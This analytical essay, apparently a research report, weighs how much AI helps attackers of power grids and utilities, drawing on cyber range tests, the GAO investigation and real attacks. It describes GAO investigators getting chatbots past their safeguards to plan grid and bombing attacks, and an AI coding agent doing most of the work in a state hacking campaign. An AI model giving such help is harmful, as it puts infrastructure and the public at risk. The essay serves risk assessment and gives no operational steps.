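The conditions favoured the models in three ways. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that researchers had turned off the safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

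The twelve successes in twelve runs are also weak evidence about other networks, because all twelve runs were on the same one. If the runs were independent, that result would be unlikely with a true success rate much below 78% on that network. The technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as an enterprise network, meaning the kind of office network that a company in any industry might have. An attacker targeting a grid would also have to deal with its control systems.

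Results on real products are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, covers challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult tier.

The price of a run may affect the number of attacks more than the success rate does. At $168 a run, $10,000 pays for about 60 runs, so an attacker with that budget can accept failing at most of them. A state team that spends six months on a target has to choose its targets more carefully. The attacker would still need a model without safeguards or a way around them, and the most likely source is a model that anyone can download. In AISI's tests, downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in 2025. AISI has since measured smaller gaps, but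 warns that downloadable models may not keep up with the newest jumps in ability.

### AI and industrial control systems

There is less evidence about the systems that run physical equipment. After the April test, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

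*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a larger study that the security company Frenos published in October 2026. Frenos gave ten models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. In 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, the three best models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that the researchers also considered frontier models succeeded 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. The best downloadable model from outside the United States succeeded 36.2% of the time, and the best American downloadable model 5.2%.

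These numbers measure planning, and a plan that satisfies a grader may still fail at a real plant. Frenos also sells security products, and it did not name the models, so outsiders can't check which ones did well. But the researchers used quite a simple setup, and their chief technology officer thought a better one would have improved the results. The most useful finding is the wide spread between models, which suggests that what AI can do in this area depends heavily on which model an attacker can get.

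The study also doesn't measure uplift, because it had no comparison with people working without AI. A specialist in industrial systems might have produced a good plan 90% of the time without AI. The uplift for that specialist would be mostly in speed, but it might be very large for a hacker who had never worked with such systems.

### AI in attacks on real utilities

In August 2026, hackers attacked several American water systems. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that investigators suspect groups linked to Iran. American officials warned that the attackers were using code written by AI. In some towns the attacks changed the water pressure, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution.

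At about the same time, a British power plant shut down for four days after hackers backed by Iran broke in, according to a *Telegraph* report cited by Axios. The shutdown did not affect Britain's wider power supply. Nobody has said publicly whether those hackers used AI. A specialist at the security company Nozomi Networks told Axios he had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks.

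The water attacks are the clearer case of AI helping to disrupt a utility, but it is hard to estimate how much it helped. The suspected Iranian hackers had studied American infrastructure for years and might have succeeded without AI. Experts told Axios that AI had not fundamentally changed how such attacks work, but had reduced the time, cost and expertise needed to understand specialised equipment. Hackers used to learn about this equipment by obtaining it or reading manuals. That understanding is knowledge in the sense used here, and it had been hard for these attackers to acquire.

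Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen something similar in attacks on organisations generally. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that their AI agents' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would lack. It said the change was in the speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks. If that is right, AI is increasing the number of attempts more than it is helping hackers carry out harder attacks.

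The timing makes this more convincing. In September and early November, officials said they had not seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, they had seen a rise in AI-assisted attacks. But some of those attackers would have struck anyway with older methods, so this doesn't show an equal rise in attacks overall.

### From a break-in to a lasting outage

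Sceptics can object that entering a network is not the same as causing a blackout, let alone a long one, and past attacks support them. In 2015 the intruders got into six organisations and disrupted three. In Poland, attackers moved freely through a large plant's systems, but defensive software stopped them at the end. The hackers in the China-backed campaign were active for years without any reported outage.

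Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 20% chance of getting into a utility and, once inside, a 5% chance of causing an outage. The overall chance is 1%. An AI system that made entry certain would raise it to 5%, a fivefold increase, but 19 in 20 attempts would still cause no outage. If the system also raised the chance of causing an outage once inside to 30%, the overall chance would be 30%. Tests like Zero Energy mainly provide evidence about the chance of getting in, but harm to customers depends just as much on what the attacker can do once inside.

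It is also hard to make an outage last. Unless an attack damages equipment, staff can often restore supply within hours, and the 2016 attackers apparently failed to cause such damage. Cyberattackers also need an understanding of the grid that burglars could do without, and what they learn about one company's control system may not carry over to the next, because utilities buy different equipment and set it up differently.

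The counterargument is that the gap is closing. Models first completed AISI's industrial simulation in the spring, and by October three could plan industrial attacks with a high rate of success. AISI's researchers saw the OpenAI models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done on its ranges before. An attacker would need to do the same kind of work on an unfamiliar system. The NCSC now expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to the headline of its *Cyber chief* (2026).

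Both positions are partly right. The objection fits the harm so far, since no public account describes electricity customers losing power in an attack that AI made possible. It is weaker as a forecast because it assumes that AI will keep finding it much harder to work out an unfamiliar control system than to get into an office network, and the results from 2026 give little reason to count on that. Physical constraints are more likely to last, because AI can't delay repair crews or damage equipment that is well protected against wrong commands.

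Active defenders could also matter, but nobody knows how much. In Poland, staff at the smaller plant kept the heating on by acting quickly. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests that include defenders. It also found that one model could build on the progress another had made on the same system. Utilities that only partly clean up after a break-in may therefore make the next attacker's work much easier.

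### AI for the people who run the grid

Defenders can use AI too. In June 2026, Dragos launched an assistant that lets utility staff ask questions in ordinary language about their equipment and its weaknesses, according to SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026). It is meant to ease a shortage of specialists, and it leaves final decisions to people. Nozomi Networks has joined an Anthropic programme that helps infrastructure operators use AI for defence. Both announcements come from companies with a commercial interest, and neither includes evidence that the tools have prevented an attack.

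The case for optimism is that AI could also help defenders, who were left short of help by the same lack of knowledge that kept attackers away from industrial systems. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) quotes experts who think AI is changing both attack and defense. Software makers are fixing flaws faster. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

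A fix helps only once it is installed, and installing one is hard for power companies. Upgrading or even testing a control system can interrupt the service it runs, as Sabin notes, and many operators lack the staff and money. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument by Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A mistake by a utility's AI agent might itself cause a blackout, while an attacker whose agent makes a mistake loses only a few hours.

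Better defence also complicates the meaning of uplift, because AI can help attackers even as the grid becomes safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hackers used to make 10 attempts a year on a country's grid and succeed in 20% of them, for 2 successes. Once both sides have AI, the hackers make 20 attempts a year and succeed in 8%, for 1.6 successes. Without AI, they would make 10 attempts against the improved defences and succeed in 4%, for 0.4 successes. AI's marginal uplift to the attackers is then a factor of four, even though successful attacks have fallen from 2 a year to 1.6.

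## What small attacks can say about large ones

Premise 5 fails for cyberattacks, because hackers face different limits from burglars, but it might still hold for physical attacks. The sceptic can point out that the many past attacks on substations have had only local effects, and infer that a large attack (one that leaves millions of customers without power for days) is very unlikely with or without AI.

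This inference, like the one about knowledge, has a selection problem. The record contains only the attacks people were able to make, so whatever stops large attacks, which is what we want to learn about, also determines which attacks we see. Someone who wanted to black out a country, but could not work out how or find enough helpers, might settle for something smaller. The record would then show some simple, local attacks and no large ones, just as it would if nobody had ever wanted to do more than rob a till during a power cut.

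### Two readings of the same record

A sceptic would say that large attacks are missing because hardly anyone wants to carry one out, so there is almost no one for AI to help. Another explanation is that some people do want to but lack the knowledge or coordination, so only small attacks happen. If so, anything that eased either limit could make attacks larger as well as more frequent.

Both readings predict a record full of small attacks, so that record can't favour one over the other. Useful evidence has to be more likely on one reading than on the other. Suppose a court case revealing a serious plan for a large attack is three times as likely if ambitious people exist but are blocked as it would be on the other reading. After learning of such a case, someone who began by thinking the two readings equally likely should put the odds at three to one, a 75% probability, that ambitious people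 exist but are blocked.

Attackers' stated aims are evidence of this kind. The north-western burglars wanted a local outage and got one, which fits the sceptic's reading. But prosecutors quoted Clendaniel, one of the Baltimore plotters, as saying the attack would "completely destroy this whole city". German prosecutors think the man arrested in September 2026 wanted large-scale blackouts, though his alleged attacks cut off no customers. So at least a few people seem to have wanted to do much more damage than they did.

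These statements are harder to judge as evidence, because people planning attacks may boast, an informant may encourage them to, and prosecutors have reason to quote the most alarming line. Clendaniel may also have been wrong about what the attack would do.

What stopped each attacker also matters. The Baltimore plot failed at coordination because the plotters confided in an informant, so it doesn't show whether they knew enough to carry out the attack. In Germany, the grid absorbed the damage. The Congressional Research Service (2023), which advises the US Congress, listed the Baltimore plot alongside the Moore County and Christmas attacks as recent physical threats to the grid. That grouping is reasonable in a briefing on security standards, but a foiled plan against a city and a successful burglary support opposite conclusions about how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities.

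Plans seized from would-be attackers would be the best evidence, because engineers could judge whether they would have worked if nobody had intervened. Technical mistakes throughout the plans would suggest that attackers lack knowledge. If the plans were sound but the plotters had too few people to carry them out, that would point to coordination as the obstacle. If nearly all the plans were modest, the sceptic would probably be right. Courts have good reason to keep the details sealed, so someone with access to the files would have to compare the plans and publish only the totals.

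### What an absence of large attacks can show

In an overview of grid modernisation, the Congressional Research Service noted that no publicly reported cyber or physical attack had caused a large-scale outage in the United States. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple statistical rule for judging how reassuring a count of zero should be, and applies it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular adverse event in the operating theatre. If something has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

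This "rule of three" follows from the chance of seeing no large events in *n* attacks, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if each attack has a probability *p* of becoming a large event. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, that happens when *n* × *p* is about 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05.

If 100 attacks have caused no large event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, 100 attacks would cause three large events on average, but about one time in twenty they would cause none.

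Large events do so much harm that even a rate far below 3% would matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary attack causes 20,000 customer-hours of outages and a large one cuts off 10 million customers for 50 hours, which is 500 million customer-hours. If 1 attack in 10,000 became a large event, large events would add an average of 50,000 customer-hours per attack. That is more than twice the harm of an ordinary attack, so most of the expected harm would come from a kind of event that had never happened.

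A single event can similarly dominate grid reliability figures. According to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*, the severity score for disturbances on the western North American grid was the highest on its chart that quarter, mainly because of one event. Some of the quarter's smaller events left equipment or customers disconnected for days but hardly affected the total.

To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000, we would need a record of about 30,000 attacks without a large event. The Federation of American Scientists' *Vulnerability of Electric Power System Assessed by CRS* (2012) describes what may be such a record, with tens of thousands of attacks on electric power targets over the years, most of them "mischief" with little or no effect. We can learn almost nothing from vandalism about people who are trying to cause a national blackout, so most of these attacks shouldn't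 count toward the 30,000.

The rule also depends on two assumptions that are doubtful here. *A Look at the Rule of Three* states the first, which is that the cases are independent. Rosenthal's group alone attacked eight substations, and those attacks provide less evidence than eight by different groups would. If 100 attacks came from only 20 groups, and each group either could or could not cause a large event, the effective sample would be 20 and the upper limit would be about 14%.

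The other assumption is that the probability stays constant, which O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook, lists among the rule's requirements. Past attacks can therefore limit the success rate of future ones only if future attackers are like past attackers. A hundred failures by beginners put no limit on what an expert could do, or a beginner with an expert's help. The two sides disagree about whether AI will make future attackers different in this way.

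The 3% upper limit is probably too high to use as an estimate. If there were 35 serious attacks a year, it would mean about one large event every year, which few people who study the grid would believe. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that using the upper limit to be cautious can backfire when the number goes into later calculations. They recommend combining the count of zero with whatever else is known.

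A run of 100 attacks with no large event is too short to settle how often large ones occur. Someone who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely should then expect about 1 in 102 future attacks to be large. An engineer who began with an estimate of 1 in 10,000, and was as confident in it as 10,000 observed attacks would justify, should expect about 1 in 10,100. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 99, and nearly all of the difference comes from what each person believed beforehand. A better estimate therefore requires studying the grid itself.

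### How the grid limits the harm

An outage can stay small because the attacker lacked knowledge or people, or because the grid's defences limited the damage. An AI system might explain something the attacker didn't know or do work that would have taken three people, but it can't take away the grid's spare lines or repair crews. If those defences are the reason harm has stayed small, they should keep working even when attackers improve, at least until somebody finds a way around them.

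Spare capacity kept customers supplied after the Metcalf attack and the German attacks of September 2026. But the Federation of American Scientists' summary says few utilities plan for losing more than one or two large components at once. Spare capacity therefore protects best against the kind of attack already on record, which is another reason to be careful about extrapolating from small attacks to large ones.

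When a fault pushes conditions outside safe limits, automatic devices disconnect lines and generators to protect them, as a circuit breaker does for the wiring in a house. This can spread a blackout, because each disconnection may put more strain on what is left. But it also saves the machinery, so operators can usually restore supply fairly soon. In August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, and some parts of the United States didn't get it back for four days. In April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, but most customers had it back by the next morning. These blackouts, neither of which was caused by an attack, suggest that the grid's defences limit how long a blackout lasts more reliably than how far it spreads.

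Solar storms can strain a whole continent's grid at once. According to *Monitoring Space Weather Effects on the North American Grid* (Olson, 2026), the grid served all connected customers throughout the severe storm of May 2024, and utilities reported no equipment outages caused by the storms of 2025. This is encouraging evidence about how the grid handles widespread stress, but an attacker, unlike a storm, can choose where to strike and try again after a failure.

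Recovery from physical damage depends on repair crews and spare equipment. American utilities send crews across the country to help one another after natural disasters, and ASIS International (2024) reports that they have extended the arrangement to cybersecurity specialists. Small utilities need this help most, and only about 100 of the 3,300 utilities in North America are large, investor-owned companies. Utilities also run programmes for sharing spare equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid*. These arrangements work best when neighbouring regions are unaffected. A large attack could leave several regions competing for the same crews and spares, so repair times after small attacks probably understate how long recovery from a large one would take.

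Operators also practise restarting a grid after a total blackout. In November 2025 a joint review by federal and industry regulators recommended more simulator training for restarts in extreme cold. PJM's *2026 Spring Restoration Drill* (2026) raises the possibility of alternating the annual exercise between spring and winter conditions. PJM runs the transmission grid in all or part of 13 American states, so even a modest improvement could help tens of millions of people.

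The grid's defences also change from year to year. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid, found that the grid performed reliably in 2025 (American Public Power Association, 2026). But breakdowns and other unplanned outages kept 9.2% of conventional generating capacity out of service, up from the usual 7% to 8%, and reserves were shrinking. Data centres also twice cut their demand suddenly by more than 1,000 megawatts, and operators had to compensate.

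NERC's chief executive, James Robb, told Congress that the continent was at risk of more frequent and more serious long disruptions, including "national consequence events" (*Testimony of James B. Robb*, 2026). He attributed this mainly to demand growing faster than supply, not to attackers. The same attack could therefore do more harm in a winter when power is short than in a mild spring, even if the attacker was no more capable.

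### What the November 2025 exercise tested

Every two years E-ISAC, which is part of NERC, holds GridEx, the largest grid security exercise in North America. The eighth took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, and senior executives and officials held a separate discussion the next day. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023, and participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose by 70%, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). Water, gas and telecommunications companies also joined.

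Utility Dive reports that the scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state. That makes it more relevant to premise 5 than any burglary, because it goes beyond the attacks in the historical record. The recommendations in NERC's March 2026 report were largely about working together. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reprints several of them. NERC recommends that the organisations that oversee regional grids improve their communication with the industry's national coordinating council, so that they can still coordinate in a large-scale emergency. It also recommends that military bases and power companies develop a shared understanding of how much electricity the bases need, and that governments clarify which technologies companies may legally use against drone threats.

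Defenders also have coordination problems, which grow with the size of an attack. A utility can handle a local outage with its own staff and a few phone calls. A national emergency would involve hundreds of companies, two governments and the armed forces, and small attacks give them very little practice at working together.

GridEx's organisers choose how severe the scenario is, so its results don't show how likely a large blackout is. In 2017 they deliberately went beyond what the grid could withstand, as the title of the Information Trust Institute's *GridEx IV pushes grid past 'breaking point'* (2017) indicates. A planned collapse in a simulation is not evidence that real attackers could cause one. The exercise is better evidence about whether people would know what to do afterwards.

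### The dispute over a national blackout

The public dispute over whether losing a few substations at once could black out a whole country dates from March 2014, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on an unpublished study by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). According to the newspaper's account, summarised in WGBH's *Small-Scale Attacks Could Bring Down U.S. Power Grid, Report Says* (2014), saboteurs could leave the entire United States without power for months by disabling a small number of substations. Jon Wellinghoff, who had recently stepped down as FERC's chairman, had been warning publicly about poor security since the Metcalf attack.

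Other officials disputed the claim. E&E News reports that FERC staff called the analysis hypothetical and that Department of Energy officials said it rested on a "highly unlikely assumption". They expected such losses to break the grid into "islands of power", with some areas keeping their supply, rather than cause a total blackout. The Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Cybersecurity* mentions a related argument about hacking, that large regional differences in the American grid may make a nationwide event less likely.

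A dramatic internal FERC email, written to help Wellinghoff prepare for a meeting at the White House, turned out to be weaker evidence than it looked. FERC later told the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee that the email's author had not seen the study when he wrote it and had relied on discussions with Wellinghoff. The email and the study were therefore not two independent warnings.

Publishing the article caused at least as fierce a dispute. Courthouse News reports that Cheryl LaFleur, FERC's acting head, said the article "crosses the line from transparency to irresponsibility", though she acknowledged that the newspaper had not named the most critical sites. A Democratic and a Republican senator asked for an investigation into the leak. Utility Dive reports that the three main associations of electric utilities supported the senators, one of whom criticised Wellinghoff by name.

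Gregory Friedman, the Department of Energy's inspector general, concluded that FERC should have classified the study, according to Physics Today's *Tighter control of grid security information urged*. Friedman (2015) then examined how FERC handled sensitive material in general in *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information*, and confirmed that people who had left the government apparently faced no penalty for disclosing it.

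Both sides of this dispute have a decent case. A precise study of how to black out a country could help someone do it, and the newspaper's readers didn't need the details to understand the warning. But keeping the study secret prevents independent engineers from checking its assumptions, so the public has to choose between a former regulator's alarm and his colleagues' reassurance. The two positions are closer than they sound. If a third of the country lost power for a week while the rest stayed lit, the officials would be right about the islands, but the loss would still be thousands of times larger than Moore County's.

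The officials' wish for secrecy is also evidence against premise 2, that a lack of knowledge is not what limits attacks. They presumably thought that attackers lacked what was in the study. This is only modest evidence, because officials often classify things out of caution. But if these officials were right, a lack of knowledge was still an obstacle to the largest attacks in 2014, a year after someone had damaged Metcalf and escaped.

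## What AI has been shown to give an attacker

If a lack of knowledge was still an obstacle to the largest attacks in 2014, it matters whether AI can now supply that knowledge. According to premise 4 of the sceptical argument, AI supplies knowledge but little else. The closest thing to a direct test came in the spring of 2026, when investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked commercial chatbots for help with attacks and then checked the results.

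### The Government Accountability Office's test

GAO carried out the audit between December 2025 and October 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It picked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok because usage statistics from April 2026 ranked them highest, and randomly assigned two to each scenario. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary users.

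Safeguards reacted on all four platforms but didn't stop them from producing attack plans, each in less than 12 hours. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were feasible. The experts also advised on which parts it could test safely. GAO judged the information viable in every case. The public version leaves out much of the detail, including which platform produced which plan. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies that asked.

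The checks also found problems. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that in one case a platform had put roads in the wrong place, and in another the investigators noticed a physical obstacle at the site. These problems didn't change GAO's verdict, but the 12 hours cover only producing the plans, not checking them. Unlike GAO, which had experts to call, an attacker working alone would have to find the errors without help or act on a plan that still contained them.

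GAO tested each platform only once. It cautioned that its sample was not statistically significant, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), an AI-written comparison of the news coverage. Four successes in four tests are still informative. If every platform had the same chance of producing a usable plan, and that chance was below 47%, all four would succeed less than 5% of the time. The two grid tests alone are much weaker evidence. At the same 5% threshold, they rule out only chances below 22%.

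These figures show how often a chatbot will produce a plan, but they don't measure uplift, because GAO had no comparison group doing the same task without AI. The results are therefore compatible with a large uplift or none. The random assignment can make the test sound like a randomised trial of AI's effect, but GAO used it only to match scenarios to platforms, and everyone in the test used AI.

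The testers were also professionals, and GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. A beginner might not know what to ask for or how to recognise a bad answer, so would probably have got a worse plan. But a beginner would also have done worse without AI, so may not have gained less from it. In a study of about 5,000 customer-support workers, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised productivity by about 15% on average, with much larger gains for the least experienced workers and very small ones for the most experienced. Planning an attack may be very different from answering customers, but if the same pattern holds, a test with professionals understates how much AI adds for beginners.

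GAO says it did the study partly because AI empowers less-skilled people by filling gaps in their knowledge. That may well be true, but the study did not show it, since GAO tested no unskilled people.

Nobody carried out any of the plans either. An expert can judge whether a plan makes sense, but not whether a particular person could follow it without getting hurt or losing their nerve. A feasible attack on a grid may also cut off no customers, as happened in the German attacks of September 2026. GAO's summary gives no estimate of how many customers the two grid plans would have cut off, or for how long, so we can't say how much harm they would have done even if they had worked perfectly.

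According to news reports, the companies mostly discussed safeguards in their replies. Anthropic said it took the finding seriously and accepted that persistent testers can extract harmful material from a chatbot, but said it could not verify GAO's results. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI welcomed the opportunity to respond and referred to "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. All four told GAO that they had made improvements since the spring.

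Google's point is fair but only partly reassuring. Newer models may have better safeguards, but they are also more capable, so they could give more help to anyone who gets past them.

Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, drew a much stronger conclusion than the test supports. She said that unless Congress acts, it is a question of "when — not if" someone uses AI to plan and carry out a major attack. GAO was more careful, calling misuse of the technology "a growing risk to national and economic security". The test is good evidence that widely used chatbots would help with such planning in early 2026, but it provides very little evidence about how many people would use that help or whether they would have managed without it.

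### Old information, assembled quickly

A plan can be new even when every fact in it is public, because somebody has to choose the relevant facts, notice which ones conflict, and work out what follows from them together. GAO's finding that the information "wasn't new" therefore doesn't settle whether AI helps an attacker, although a chatbot that only repeats public facts adds nothing to what a search engine can find.

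Officials have sometimes treated compiling public information as sensitive. In 2003 *The Washington Post* reported on Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University who had used public sources to map the fibre-optic network connecting American businesses. Some officials and executives who saw the map wanted it kept from the public, although anyone with enough patience could have made it. They apparently thought that few people had that patience. A chatbot that does the same kind of work in an afternoon would remove most of the protection this provided, even if it used only public information.

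Combining facts is therefore a separate kind of help from finding them. It counts as knowledge in the sense used here, so premise 4 still holds. But it weakens the usual argument that AI's knowledge is worthless to an attacker because the attacker could have looked it up.

AI's ability to combine facts probably adds little to attacks of the kind already on record. The north-western burglars didn't need a sophisticated plan to cut off power to thousands of customers. Combining facts should matter more for attacks that depend on understanding how a whole network responds, but plausible plans for those attacks are also the most likely to be wrong. GAO's public findings don't show whether its grid plans involved any such understanding.

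GAO also says that the platforms did in hours what would otherwise have taken weeks or months. It did not time anyone working without AI, so its figure for work without AI is a judgement, though perhaps a well-informed one. It also doesn't say whether the weeks are working time or calendar time. Four weeks of full-time work is 160 hours, so doing it in 12 hours would be about 13 times as fast. But someone who works on a plan for five hours a week over four weeks spends only 20 hours, so AI could save them as little as 8 hours of work, even though the plan would be ready much sooner.

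### Whether planning time held attackers back

A large saving of time matters only if time was scarce. Planning is one part of preparing an attack, and an attacker may also have to get materials, practise, wait for an opportunity and find the nerve. Computer scientists have a formula for this, Amdahl's law, which gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job. If planning takes a fraction *f* of the total time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

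**1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)**

Suppose an attack takes twelve weeks to prepare, including four weeks of planning, and AI cuts the planning to one day. Planning becomes 28 times as fast, but the whole preparation becomes only about 1.5 times as fast, because the other eight weeks remain. If planning and other desk work had taken nine-tenths of the time, making them 28 times as fast would have made the whole preparation about 7.6 times as fast. Physical sabotage is probably closer to the first case. State hacking is closer to the second, since the 2015 attackers spent about six months studying Ukrainian companies from their computers.

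The public record gives little sign that planning time was a serious obstacle for low-tech attackers. Rosenthal's group carried out seven attacks within three weeks, an average of at most three and a half days apart. The man arrested in Germany in September 2026 allegedly had notes on far more targets than he attacked, which suggests he had plenty of time for research. The Baltimore plotters had an informant among their contacts, so if they had planned faster, the FBI might just have arrested them sooner.

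But all of these people got as far as an attack or a serious plot. The record leaves out anyone who gave up because the planning was too tedious, and evidence from other kinds of crime suggests there could be quite a few of them.

In 1980 West Germany began fining motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet. Pat Mayhew, Ronald Clarke and David Elliott found in a 1989 study that motorcycle thefts fell by more than 60% over the next six years, and that thefts of cars and bicycles rose far too little to make up the difference. A thief only had to bring a helmet to get around the new obstacle, but people who steal on impulse rarely have one with them.

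Delay can also prevent violence. In 2017 Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin compared American states over several decades and estimated that making gun buyers wait a few days reduced gun homicides by about 17%. Presumably some people calm down while they wait. If the same is true of sabotage, weeks of planning might stop some attacks by giving people time to reconsider, and an AI assistant that produced a plan in one evening would remove that protection.

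Both studies are about impulsive acts, and it isn't clear how many grid attacks are impulsive. A small obstacle might have stopped the Christmas burglars, but it seems unlikely to have stopped the Berlin groups, which write long political letters explaining themselves. Saving attackers time would probably increase attempts by opportunists more than attempts by committed extremists. Opportunists also tend to get caught quickly and cause shorter outages, so harm might increase less than the number of attacks.

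### Chatbots in actual attacks

GAO's investigators tested chatbots, but people have also used them in a few real attacks. The first to attract much attention was the explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025. The county sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of ChatGPT a "game-changer" and said it was the first such case he knew of in the United States. He was referring to how new this was, and the police did not show that the attack would have failed without ChatGPT.

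The help may not have mattered much, because the attacker was a serving special forces soldier who already had far more skill than most people. He killed himself at the scene. Seven other people suffered minor injuries, and the hotel was barely damaged.

On 17 May 2025 a 25-year-old man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. According to federal court papers, he had used an AI chat program to look for technical information. Prosecutors charged an alleged accomplice, who they said had supplied materials and taken part in experiments. The accused man died in custody before trial. Investigators did not say publicly that the chatbot had been decisive, and if the allegations were true, the bomber also had practical help of a kind that a chatbot can't give.

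People disagree most sharply about whether AI's help mattered in the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people. Investigators recovered the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT. A year after the shooting, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and said that a person who had given the same answers would be facing a murder charge. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual information widely available from public sources and had not encouraged violence.

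Both could be right, because they are answering different questions. An accomplice can be guilty of helping with a crime even if the criminal could easily have found the same help elsewhere. Marginal uplift is only what the help added beyond what the criminal could have found elsewhere. A court that found OpenAI liable would therefore not have shown that AI made the shooting more likely or more deadly.

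A 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025. He had reportedly used ChatGPT for months while preparing. A stabbing takes almost no technical knowledge, so any help from the chatbot was probably in organising his thoughts or persisting with his plan. Singapore's Internal Security Department has described two radicalised teenagers who used chatbots, one to write a pledge of allegiance to Islamic State and the other to look for technical information. The authorities stopped both before they attacked anyone, and did not present the chatbot as the cause of either plot.

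ABC News reports that authorities have found AI use in the planning of mass shootings in Florida and Canada. In the Canadian case, the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, the public debate has been mostly about whether OpenAI should have warned the police, and much less about whether the chatbot helped the killer. ABC News also reports that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. These users were evidently willing and had a capable assistant, so something else must have stopped them. It could have been a refusal, a ban, a lack of parts or a lack of skill, and each would suggest something different about uplift.

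Police and courts do not appear to have described chatbot use in any attack or plot against a power grid. This is unsurprising for the best-known American attacks, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three days before the Moore County attack, and most of the burglaries in the north-west happened within the next four weeks.

The lack of any public mention of chatbots in later cases is also only weak evidence that attackers didn't use them. Suppose that a third of attackers use a chatbot while preparing, and that officials mention it publicly half the time. Each case then has a one in six chance of producing a public mention. Roughly six of the grid cases described so far have an identified suspect and happened after chatbots became common. With six cases, the chance that none would produce a mention is (5/6)⁶, or about a third. In the closest case involving a utility, the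 hacking of American water systems in August 2026, officials warned that the attackers were using code written by AI.

Even when police do find that an attacker used a chatbot, that alone also doesn't show that the chatbot made a difference. In an early 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 34% of American adults, and 58% of those under 30, said they had used ChatGPT. If AI had no effect on violence, we would still expect more than half of young attackers to have used it for something. Many would have used it to prepare, as earlier attackers used search engines. The number of attacks in which police find chatbot use will therefore rise as more people use chatbots, whether or not chatbots make attacks more common.

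A better sign of uplift would be attackers who succeeded at something that people with their background had not managed before. None of the violent cases above clearly fits. The soldier in Las Vegas had training, the bomber in Palm Springs allegedly had a partner, and the shootings and the stabbing used methods that untrained people have used for decades.

### The kinds of help compared

Chatbots helped these attackers mainly by finding information, as premise 4 predicts. But these were physical attacks, for which a chatbot can do little else, and most date from 2025. The premise looks much weaker for crimes committed entirely on computers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people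 stepping in at only a few points.

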